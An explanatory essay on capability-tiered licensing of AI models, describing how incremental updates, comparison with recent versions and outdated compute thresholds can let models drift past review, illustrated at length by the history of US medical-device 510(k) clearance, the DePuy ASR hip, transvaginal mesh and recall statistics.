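# Tiered Licensing of AI Models by Capability, and How to Stop Small Changes Adding Up Past a Threshold

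## What tiered licensing is and how drift past a threshold happens

Under tiered licensing, a product needs government permission before it goes into use, and the more dangerous it could be, the more evidence the government requires. New drugs and nuclear reactors have long needed similar permission. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed tiered licensing for AI models, the trained programs behind services such as ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

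Developers keep changing AI models after release, and the measures that separate dangerous models from harmless ones go out of date. Either problem can leave a dangerous model on the market with a light review or none, even though nobody has broken a rule. Both are forms of drift, which happens when a product moves away from what the regulator reviewed, or a threshold no longer matches the risk it stood for, and no new review follows. The best-documented case comes from medicine. Since 1976, US manufacturers have brought most moderate-risk devices that need review to market by comparing them with devices already on sale, and over the decades those comparisons have formed long chains.

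### What makes a licence different

A licence is government permission that a developer must hold before it trains, uses or releases a model. The government can refuse a licence or later withdraw it. Under a registration rule, a developer only has to tell the government who it is and what it is building, and the government cannot refuse a correctly completed form. Writers on AI policy sometimes conflate the two. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025), an assessment of current AI regulation, treats the licensing done by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a kind of registration. The difference matters for drift because a licensing authority can block the release of a changed model, while a register can only record the change.

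Disclosure rules require developers to publish information, but nobody has to approve what they publish. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state bills, from California, New York and Michigan, that would require large developers to publish a "Safety and Security Protocol" explaining how they assess and reduce risks and protect their systems.

In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's work against a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its lifecycle, which would include every change after release. The auditor produces a finding, and a separate rule has to determine whether it blocks anything. Audits and licences can be confused when a law licenses the auditors instead of the models. Under a draft federal bill described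 in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a centre in the Commerce Department would license the auditing organisations, and developers would pay $1 million for each violation.

Under a liability system, someone who is harmed sues, and a court makes the developer pay. This requires no tiers, so there is no threshold for a model to drift past. But it comes too late to prevent the first disaster, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer owns.

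US policy in 2026 was a borderline case of licensing. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of the most advanced models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of these steps, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that together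 they amount to licensing in practice.

That is about half right under the definition above. The government did hold back one release and withdraw others, but it had no law requiring developers to apply and be judged by public criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published the framework it finalized in August. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent sources.) If the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has drifted past it.

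### Why regulators use tiers

A full review assesses a product on its own evidence and takes the regulator and the maker a lot of time and money. Requiring one for every product would overwhelm the agency, but dangerous products would get through if there were no reviews at all. Regulators therefore sort models or developers into tiers, which are classes that each carry their own set of duties. A threshold is the measured value at which a model or developer moves into a higher tier.

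US medical devices fall into three such tiers. Class I holds low-risk products, most of which need no review before sale. Class II holds moderate-risk products, which usually need 510(k) clearance, a finding that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. Class III holds high-risk products, which usually need premarket approval (PMA), and this requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Clearance and approval both count as licences here, because a device that needs one cannot lawfully be sold without it. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) gives government estimates for about 50,000 devices that manufacturers listed with the FDA between 2002 and 2007: 67% were exempt from review, 31% came through 510(k) clearance, 1% through PMA, and 1% through special programmes. These shares do not match the classes exactly, because a few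 Class III devices came through the lighter 510(k) route.

Those percentages show how much work tiers save, but a heavier tier also gives makers a reason to stay out of it. The Institute of Medicine found that manufacturers mostly preferred the 510(k) route, even for more complex devices, because PMA was so burdensome. A company with two lawful routes to market will generally plan its product around the less burdensome one.

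AI tiers can depend on the model or on its developer. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US House proposed in July 2026, would have varied its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act instead sets extra obligations for a category of model, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk."

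As of early December 2026, the United States and the European Union have some tiers for advanced AI but have not enacted a general licence for it. Besides the EU's Act, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks. CSIS reports that Illinois has approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, that also requires outside evaluation. Three serious federal bills are before Congress, which has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that one of these, the MONITOR Act, would create a true licence by requiring approval before release. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors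 have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How developers make and change a model

A licensing authority has to understand what it is licensing. A modern language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment in trillions of words of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant.

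Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs. Developers use this stage to teach models to reason at length and refuse dangerous requests, among other things.

A model can change in many ways after its initial training. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further, usually on much less data, to specialise it or change its style. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can do this. In distillation, someone trains one model on another's outputs, which gives it much of the other's ability without copying any weights. A developer can also change what a model can do without changing its weights, either by attaching tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, or by allowing more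 computation at the time of use. For example, the developer might let the model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or run many copies and keep the best answer.

All of this can change what a model is able to do, but only some of it appears in the number that regulators most often use. That number is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the standard design, a common rule of thumb puts it at

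C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments the model trains on. Each fragment costs about two operations per weight to run forward through the model, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 operations, a little under the 10^25 above which the EU's Act presumes a model to be highly capable. Regulators like this measure for practical reasons, which the legal paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out: training compute is easy to measure and verify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

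Suppose someone fine-tunes that model on 100 million fragments. The extra compute is 6 × 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original and too little to notice in the total. Yet a fine-tune of that size can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Giving the model new tools or letting it reason longer during use adds nothing to the total. A distilled model's total excludes the compute used to train the model it was distilled from, unless the law says otherwise.

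Legislators and officials have known for some time that a model may become more dangerous if someone modifies it after review. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, covered models that showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified" to show them, even if they came with safeguards. That wording deals with changes a regulator can foresee, but it helps much less with a long series of changes that nobody planned as a whole.

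### The three routes of drift

The first way a model can drift past a threshold is through a series of updates that are each too small to trigger a review. Regulators cannot examine every change to a product, so the rules require a new review only when a change exceeds a certain size. Suppose a rule requires one whenever an update raises a model's score on a test of weapons-related biology by more than five points over the previous version. A developer could ship ten updates in a year, each adding four points, and finish forty points above the model the regulator examined without ever having to apply for a new review.

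The Institute of Medicine described the same problem in medical devices. The FDA's guidance did not require manufacturers to report every minor change, or every series of minor changes, and largely let them decide when the changes had become significant. A device on the market could therefore differ substantially from the one the agency had cleared, which the Institute called device "creep". The obvious fix in the invented example is to measure the total change since the reviewed model. The second update would then have triggered a review at eight points. Real changes to AI models are harder to add up because they have no common scale. A fine-tune, a search tool and a longer reasoning budget might each fall below its own trigger.

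On the second route, the regulator checks every version but mistakenly compares it with the previous one. Suppose a new version passes if it refuses at most two fewer out of 100 dangerous requests than the version before it. If the first version refuses 98 and each later version refuses two fewer, the eleventh refuses only 78, even though all ten new versions correctly passed the test.

Whether small changes can add up past a threshold depends on which earlier version a changed product is compared with. This could be the last version, the first, or the last one to have a full review. Medical device law lets a manufacturer compare its product with a recently cleared device that was itself cleared by comparison, a practice the Institute of Medicine calls "piggybacking". Even if a regulator required a review of every update, small changes could still add up if each review compared the product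 only with a recent version.

In the third route, no licensed product changes, but the ability that the threshold stood for comes to need less compute while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a law sets the threshold for the top tier at the amount of training compute that a model needs, in the year the law passes, to give serious help with a biological weapon. If developers then cut the compute needed for that ability to a third every year, after four years a model can have it with one eighty-first of the threshold compute and fall in the lowest tier.

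The weakness arises because the threshold is set in training compute, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes as a proxy for ability, itself a proxy for risk. The paper warns that definitions with several layers of proxy are especially prone to stop serving their purpose. The main worry is that better training methods let developers build highly capable models below the threshold. Even the strictest review cannot catch these models, because their developers never have to apply. Someone has to move the threshold, and if it is written into a statute, legislators have to pass another statute to change it. Medical-device law has fifty years of experience with the other two routes but offers less guidance on this one, since the FDA classifies devices by type and risk and has no single number that could become outdated.

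## How medical-device clearance let small changes accumulate

Before 1976 an American company could sell a new artificial hip without proving to the government that it was safe or that it worked. Federal law dealt mainly with misleading labels and unhygienic manufacturing. The Medical Device Amendments, which became law on 28 May 1976, created the three device classes and let the FDA keep the riskiest devices off the market until it had reviewed them.

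### How a sorting rule became the main route to market

Thousands of devices were already on sale. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Kessler and Phillips, 2010) describes how the FDA grouped them into types, asked 16 expert panels which class suited each type, and wrote more than 1,700 classification rules.

Congress placed any device that reached the market after 1976 in Class III by default, which meant it needed premarket approval, unless the FDA found it substantially equivalent to a type of older device that was in Class I or II or had no class yet. Section 510(k) of the federal food and drug law required manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they began selling a device, which gave the agency time to decide whether it was equivalent. The comparison was originally a way of sorting devices into classes. If a company designed a slightly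 different infusion pump, the FDA would confirm that it was an infusion pump and put it in the class that the experts had chosen for those pumps after, in theory, considering the risk.

The default created more work than the FDA could handle. According to the Institute of Medicine, the agency would have had to process a growing number of PMA applications or move device types down from Class III one at a time, which was slow and laborious. Congress had not defined "substantially equivalent", so the FDA read the phrase broadly and cleared many novel products under it. Kessler and Phillips, who broadly defend the programme, add that Class II devices should have had to meet mandatory performance standards, which the agency proved unable to develop. Comparison with an older product took the place of those standards.

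The FDA also cleared some high-risk devices through the 510(k) route. If a Class III type had been on sale before 1976, new versions could use this route until the FDA wrote a rule requiring PMAs for that type. Congress meant this exception to be temporary, and in 1990 it told the agency to set a schedule for ending it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that 19 Class III types, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use the 510(k) route in December 2012.

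In the first years after 1976, manufacturers could compare their products only with pre-1976 devices. Each clearance added another device they could cite as a predicate, and companies learned that they were more likely to succeed by citing a recent product that closely resembled their own. By 2010, Kessler and Phillips described comparison with a pre-1976 device as unusual. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) studied the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The predicates cited for these meshes had entered the market only about four and a half years earlier on average, and just one mesh directly cited a pre-1976 device. A typical new mesh descended from 33 earlier devices over about seven generations of predicates.

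The 1976 law did not clearly allow chained comparisons, since it referred to equivalence to older types of device. By 1989 the FDA feared that a court would rule against them and force many new devices into the PMA system, so it asked Congress to approve its existing practice. Congress did so in 1990, in an amendment that defined substantial equivalence for the first time and let a manufacturer use any lawfully marketed device as a predicate, without showing equivalence to anything sold before 1976.

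The House committee behind the change expected it to raise standards gradually. A new device could now be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent, so predicates would improve as products did. But a company could still choose a mediocre predicate, and the FDA had no power to insist on another. The law excluded only devices that the FDA had removed from the market or that a court had found adulterated or misbranded, and the agency seldom used those powers. The FDA estimated in 2010 that 29% of the devices it had cleared had never gone on sale or were no longer available. The Institute of Medicine noted that all of them could still serve as predicates.

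### The order of a reviewer's decisions

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) explains how a reviewer applies the 1990 definition. The decisions come in a fixed order:

1. The reviewer checks that the predicate is eligible. It may be a pre-1976 device that does not need a PMA, a device that the FDA has put in Class I or II, or a device that itself came through 510(k) clearance.
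2. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. A different disease or group of patients does not necessarily make it a different use.
3. The reviewer compares the technology. If there is no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features, the device is equivalent.
4. If the technology does differ, the reviewer asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the device is not equivalent and cannot be cleared.
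5. If they do not, the manufacturer has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Most applications end at the third step. From 2005 to 2007, only about 15% of submissions for Class II and III devices involved new technological characteristics. Applications that reach the fifth step usually rely on laboratory tests, such as those for strength, wear and compatibility with living tissue. The FDA says 510(k) submissions do not typically include clinical data.

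The second and fifth steps allow some leeway. A product can move to a new group of patients while its "intended use" stays the same on paper. Under the "as safe and effective" standard, the FDA will consider a device that carries more risk than its predicate for the same or greater benefit, or one that brings less benefit at the same or lower risk, and its reviewers then weigh the risks against the benefits. That is sensible for a single comparison, because few new products are better in every respect. In a chain, however, the next manufacturer can use the slightly riskier device as its predicate.

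The five steps never require the reviewer to decide whether the device is safe in its own right, which a PMA reviewer must do. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that nobody may ever have assessed the safety of the predicate either.

### Using several predicates at once

A manufacturer can also cite more than one predicate. It can use multiple predicates to combine the functions of several earlier devices in one product, or a "split" predicate to take the intended use from one device and the technology from another. Each part then has a precedent, but the combination may be new.

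Repeated clearances, each based on a slightly different predicate, can produce a device that no longer resembles the original. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) call this process "predicate creep". Their paper, *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traces the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a system that lets a surgeon operate through robotic arms. It finds 50 different devices under 15 FDA product codes, including those for surgical gauze and powered operating tables. These devices range from ordinary keyhole-surgery tools to a computer-controlled machine, and the large changes came when manufacturers combined several well-understood devices into a new kind.

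In 2010 the FDA became worried about these practices. An internal analysis had found more adverse-event reports, on average, for devices with more than five predicates. That could be because combining predicates is risky, or because complicated devices need more predicates and go wrong more often. The FDA's device centre proposed restricting or ending split predicates, and manufacturers objected that this would discourage innovation. In January 2011 the centre said it would stop using the term "split predicate" and would issue guidance on when several predicates were appropriate.

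Citing multiple predicates also makes a device's ancestry very hard to follow. In *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, Robles (2021) started from the 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. Their makers had cited more than 1,800 predicates. Two links further back, there were more than 17,000 citations, but many pointed to the same products, leaving only about 3,400 separate devices. Because paperwork was missing, Robles could completely map just 9% of the 532 devices through four links. Even the FDA's own data systems could not trace the decisions on which its current clearances were based, the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011.

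### Who decides whether a change needs review

Many device changes do not reach the FDA. Under federal regulations, a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer itself judges whether a change meets this standard. If it decides that a change does not, it records its reasoning in an internal document, known in the industry as a "letter to file", and starts selling the changed device. FDA inspectors can ask to see records of design changes, but manufacturers do not routinely send them to the agency.

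In its 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version in their most recently cleared 510(k), and to consider the combined effect of every change since then.

Comparing a device with its last cleared version is the right way to catch changes that are individually too small to report, but it has two weaknesses. First, the company adds up its own changes, under guidance that is not legally binding, and it has the most to lose from a new review. Second, the total resets to zero with each clearance. Suppose a company shortens a bone screw by half a millimetre four times, decides that the two-millimetre total needs clearance, applies, and gets it. The shorter screw becomes the new baseline, and the company can start again from there.

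Even when a change needs a submission, the review may be brief. Since 1998, a manufacturer that modifies its own device has been able to file a Special 510(k), which the FDA generally reviews within 30 days instead of the usual 90, using summaries of the test results rather than the complete reports. The FDA first limited this option to changes that affected neither the device's intended use nor its fundamental technology. The FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019) dropped that limit. A change can now qualify if there is a well-established way to test it and a reviewer can judge the results from a summary. This includes some changes to the patients or diseases a device is for. If the FDA thinks a change needs more scrutiny, it converts the application to an ordinary one.

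The Special 510(k) is reasonable in that the FDA has already examined the earlier device and the manufacturer knows it well. But the predicate is always the company's own existing product, and the review focuses on what has changed. After several rounds, the reviewer may be assessing a small change to a device that is quite different from the last one for which anyone at the FDA read the full test reports.

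The stricter route, premarket approval (PMA), has a similar problem. A company that changes an approved device can file a supplement to the original PMA instead of starting again. The FDA asks for as much new evidence as the change seems to need, which often does not include a clinical trial. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*, counted 5,829 supplements to 77 original approvals for pacemakers and other implanted heart devices between 1979 and 2012, with a median of 50 per approval. A patient could therefore receive a device whose main evidence came from a much older model. PMA supplements have two advantages over 510(k) chains. They start from direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, and they can be traced because they all attach to one company's file.

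### The DePuy ASR hip

An artificial hip has a ball fixed to the thigh bone and a cup set into the pelvis. In most designs, the metal or ceramic ball turns against plastic. DePuy, owned by Johnson & Johnson, made the ASR with a metal ball and a metal cup. This combination was expected to wear less, and it allowed a larger ball, which was less likely to slip out of place.

The idea was old. Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA records, some of them obtained through freedom-of-information requests, to trace the ancestry of the ASR XL version back more than five decades through 95 devices, among them 52 cups or parts of cups. At the far end were three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. In a passage quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the authors explain that all three had gone out of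 use long before the ASR XL appeared, because patients needed repeat surgery so much more often than with other hips. Sharma, Bindumadhavan and colleagues (2023), in *Revision Arthroplasty for Bilateral McKee-Farrar Hip Prostheses 48 Years Following Implantation*, say that the McKee-Farrar tended to come loose early and lost favour once surgeons had a metal-on-plastic alternative. (Their own patient was a lucky exception.)

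In August 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR cup system. The file, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics republishes, lists three predicates: DePuy's Pinnacle line of metal-on-metal cups, a metal joint from its competitor Wright Medical, and the heads and adapter sleeves of DePuy's Ultima hip. It also lists the ASR as Class III, the high-risk category, although the device was cleared through the route for moderate-risk devices. In July 2008 the agency cleared the ASR XL, with the 2005 system among its predicates. The Innolitics copy of that file lists the new parts as cups of 64 to 70 millimetres and heads of 57 to 63 millimetres, so on paper the ASR XL was the same hip in larger sizes.

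DePuy did not have to run a clinical study for the 2008 clearance. Each of the ASR XL's main features had a precedent: its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head, although the head was bigger than those of its predicates. RAPS reports that no earlier device had combined all three. In the records, Ardaugh and colleagues found a line of clearances leading back to three abandoned hip implants. A summary by Lefkovich and Rothenberg doesn't fit with that finding, because it gives the impression that clinical trials and safe use had shown the source devices to be sound.

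The failures appeared in other countries' registers of joint replacements. Australia's reported a high rate of repeat surgery in September 2008, only two months after the XL was cleared in the United States. The ASR was already in use by then, and the problem was reportedly visible in the Australian data after nine months of use. In 2010 the register for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* describes the mechanism: the ASR's cup wore faster than those of comparable designs, and patients had more cobalt and chromium in their blood. Metal-on-metal hips in general can also cause pseudotumours, which are masses of inflamed tissue around the joint. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand",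 and began a worldwide recall in August 2010.

A clinical trial might well have caught this, since the Australian register showed it so soon. It is less clear that choosing a better predicate would have helped, because the ASR's immediate predicates were on the market and none of the five steps required a reviewer to look past them to the McKee-Farrar.

### Mesh, from hernias to the pelvic floor

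Surgical mesh is a sheet that surgeons implant to strengthen weak tissue. After 1976, panels for orthopaedics, for general and plastic surgery, and for gastroenterology and urology reviewed it, and all three recommended Class II. None was a gynaecology panel. The FDA defined mesh as any metal or polymer screen that reinforced "soft tissue or bone where weakness exists", which was broad enough to include both hernia patches and vaginal implants.

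*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 devices to two ancestors, Mersilene and Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling. Mersilene, the older of the two, was a polyester mesh that Ethicon, another Johnson & Johnson company, had sold for hernia repair since the 1950s.

In November 1996, the FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh for stress urinary incontinence, in which physical activity makes a woman leak urine. Surgeons placed it under the urethra through an incision in the vagina, which was a new part of the body for mesh. Its predicate was Mersilene. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor, and little was known at the time about the area's mechanical properties or what a good mesh for it would be.

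The next device was made of a different material. In January 1998 the FDA cleared Ethicon's Tension Free Vaginal Tape, a strip of polypropylene mesh with needles for inserting it. Its only predicate was ProteGen, a mesh impregnated with collagen. In the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *PUBOUURETHRAL SLING*, Ethicon described the two products as technologically the same because both were meshes that supported the urethra, and said any differences raised no new questions of safety and effectiveness.

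Fourteen months later, on 17 March 1999, Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen. Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *ProteGen* quotes the company's reason: more patients than expected had suffered vaginal erosion, in which the mesh wears through the vaginal wall, and wounds that reopened. The recall did not affect the clearances based on ProteGen. New applicants could still have cited the product, because a voluntary recall does not disqualify a predicate. Zargar and Carr later counted 103 meshes descended from ProteGen's clearance and 183 descended from Mersilene.

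The use then changed again, to repairing pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, uterus or bowel bulges into the vagina. A prolapse repair may need to support much more tissue than an incontinence sling does. Surgeons had begun cutting hernia mesh to shape for these repairs, and manufacturers followed. Innolitics' *MENTOR SUSPEND SLING* describes a sling whose maker cited ProteGen as a predicate and already listed prolapse repair among its uses. In 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh made specifically for prolapse. Over the next few years companies began selling kits and kept adding new insertion tools, anchors and materials.

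Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the 510(k) submissions for any of the 61 devices. For the 29 mesh products whose first randomised trial they could date, the trial was always published after clearance, by a median of five years and in one case by 14. "No evidence" is slightly too strong for the whole family, since Ethicon's 1998 summary mentions clinical evaluations of its tape, though it gives no numbers. The FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) supports the main finding. It acknowledges that the agency typically cleared these products without relying on clinical data, and mostly looked at mechanical performance and material safety, using bench and animal tests.

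By 2010, American surgeons were inserting mesh through the vagina in roughly 75,000 prolapse operations a year, according to industry estimates in the same document. The FDA reviewed the published studies and found that about 10% of women had mesh erosion within 12 months. More than half of those with erosion from non-absorbable synthetic mesh needed an operation to remove it, and some needed two or three. Pain could continue after the mesh was removed. The agency found no conclusive evidence that the mesh gave better results than a repair without it. It moved the product to Class III in 2016 and ordered the last manufacturers to stop selling it in 2019. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 100,000 lawsuits over mesh for prolapse and incontinence were under way by late 2017.

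The incontinence slings turned out better. In 2011 the FDA and its advisers put the rate of erosion at about 2% after a year and considered the longer-established slings safe and effective. Those products are still in Class II. Devices that worked reasonably well and devices that the FDA eventually forced off the market had therefore descended from the same recalled product and passed the same test. A bad ancestor does not prove that a device is bad, but the clearance process gave the FDA no way to tell which devices were safe before women received the implants.

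### What the Supreme Court said about equivalence

The US Supreme Court had described this limitation in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in June 1996, less than five months before ProteGen's clearance. Lora Lohr, a Florida woman, needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. She blamed a defective lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart, and sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. Medtronic argued that she could not sue because the FDA had cleared the device and federal law overrides state requirements that differ from federal ones.

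The Court let her case proceed. It adopted the lower court's remark that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had only allowed Medtronic to sell a pacemaker equivalent to a device from before 1976. It had not required any particular design, and nobody had formally reviewed the safety of either device. The justices also noted that a PMA review took the agency about 1,200 hours and a 510(k) review about 20.

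Lohr's pacemaker lead was cleared before Congress added "as safe and effective" to the law in 1990, so the remark is a little harsh as a description of the later process. Reviewers now consider safety when a device's technology differs from its predicate's, but only by comparison with the predicate. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had assessed the product itself. Together, the two rulings give manufacturers a legal incentive to choose the harder route, though evidently one too weak to make most of them take it.

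### Which kinds of drift the two cases show

The hip shows how devices can drift when a regulator compares each one with recent versions. The FDA reviewed DePuy's ASR XL, as it had reviewed the 2005 system, and found each close enough to products already on sale. But part of the drift came from combining features of several predicates, and a limit on how far a device may differ from any one predicate might not have caught that.

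Most of the mesh chain drifted in the same way, with the product's use changing as much as its design. The problem was also partly an outdated threshold. The experts who put mesh in Class II were judging the products of the 1970s. The FDA kept that classification for 14 years after it first cleared a mesh for prolapse, so devices with a different risk stayed in a tier chosen for products such as hernia patches.

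Changes can also accumulate when a manufacturer decides they are too small to report. Johnson & Johnson began selling a prolapse mesh kit called Prolift in 2005 because it believed an existing clearance for a similar mesh already covered it. The FDA disagreed when it found out, and cleared the kit only in 2008. Researchers may have missed many more cases like this, because they reconstruct predicate chains from the FDA's public files, which don't include changes that companies approve for themselves.

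## Whether chained clearances caused harm, and what was reformed

The hip and the mesh are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often devices cleared by comparison fail. To estimate that rate, researchers usually count recalls. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* describes a recall as an action to address a problem with a device that violates FDA law. The FDA sorts recalls by how much harm the fault could do. Class I recalls are the most serious, for faults that are likely to injure or kill someone, whereas device classes run the other way, with Class I the least risky.

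### Why a share of recalls is not a rate

Critics of the 510(k) route most often cite *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011). The paper traced how devices had reached the market in 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009, all involving devices that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and eight (7%) were exempt from review. The paper concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

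An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls were a small number in perspective, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. She had a point. Maisel counted 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009, which works out at about one of these recalls for every 600 clearances. (That is only a rough rate, since some of the recalled devices may have been older.)

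The 71% figure is the share of recalled devices that had 510(k) clearance. To judge the route, one needs the share of 510(k) devices that had a recall, and the two can point in opposite directions. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, give both sets of numbers, for devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017:

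| Route | Devices | Devices with a Class I recall | Share of all devices with a Class I recall | Rate within the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 216 | 93% | 0.8% |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 16 | 7% | 5.2% |

Devices cleared through the 510(k) route were recalled at less than a sixth of the rate of PMA devices. The route still accounted for nearly all recalls, because 99% of the devices came through it. If the two routes had been equally risky, its share of recalls would have been about 99%, slightly higher than it was. The share alone therefore doesn't show that the 510(k) route was more dangerous.

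Dubin and colleagues followed the devices until the end of 2019 and adjusted for how long each had been on the market. At any given time, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first Class I recall. The chance of any recall within nine years was about 32% for PMA devices and 13% for 510(k) devices.

This doesn't mean the lighter review is safer. PMA devices include pacemakers and other products that can kill a patient when they fail, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after approval. A fair test would compare similar devices sent through both routes, and neither study does that. Recall rates also vary a lot within the 510(k) route. Dubin and colleagues found that 16% of radiology devices were recalled, compared with under 3% of physical medicine devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*,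 Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2% of cleared plastic surgery devices were recalled.

Which route has more dangerous recalls per device can also depend on whether a modified product counts as a new device. Dubin and colleagues treated each original PMA as a single device, however many supplements the company later added, and the FDA's database lists a recall under the original approval even when a supplement introduced the fault. A significantly changed 510(k) device needs a new clearance, so it counts as a new one. This difference makes the PMA rate look worse. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues, which probably included supplements, counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and found that 510(k) devices were twice as likely to have a Class I recall.

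Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm too. The FDA classified the DePuy hip recall as Class II, the middle category, so a count of Class I recalls excludes it. Essure, a sterilisation implant made by Bayer, raised major safety concerns and left the market without a formal recall.

Researchers still publish the share of recalled devices that came through a given route without the recall rate for that route. Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* describes a study of 137 Class I recall events between 2013 and 2022, which affected 157 heart devices. About 71% of those devices had come through the 510(k) route, but again, that share is little help in judging how risky the route is.

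### Whether a recalled predicate predicts a recall

Studies that compare 510(k) devices with one another avoid the worst of this problem, because every device had the same kind of review. The medical journal JAMA published two such studies in January 2023.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 through 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Like Zuckerman's figure, this does not show how many trouble-free devices cited such predicates, so the study also made a comparison with a matched group of predicates. Devices descended from a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

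That is a large difference, but most such devices probably still avoid a Class I recall. If the matched group's risk was close to the 0.8% that Dubin and colleagues found for all cleared devices, the risk for these devices would be 6.4 times that, or about 5%.

The cause of the difference is less clear. A new device could inherit a design fault from its predicate, which would be direct evidence against chained clearance. But some kinds of product, such as those that keep patients alive, have many recalls whoever makes them, and a new product of that kind will cite an older one. The same company may also have made both devices in the same badly run factory. Matching reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

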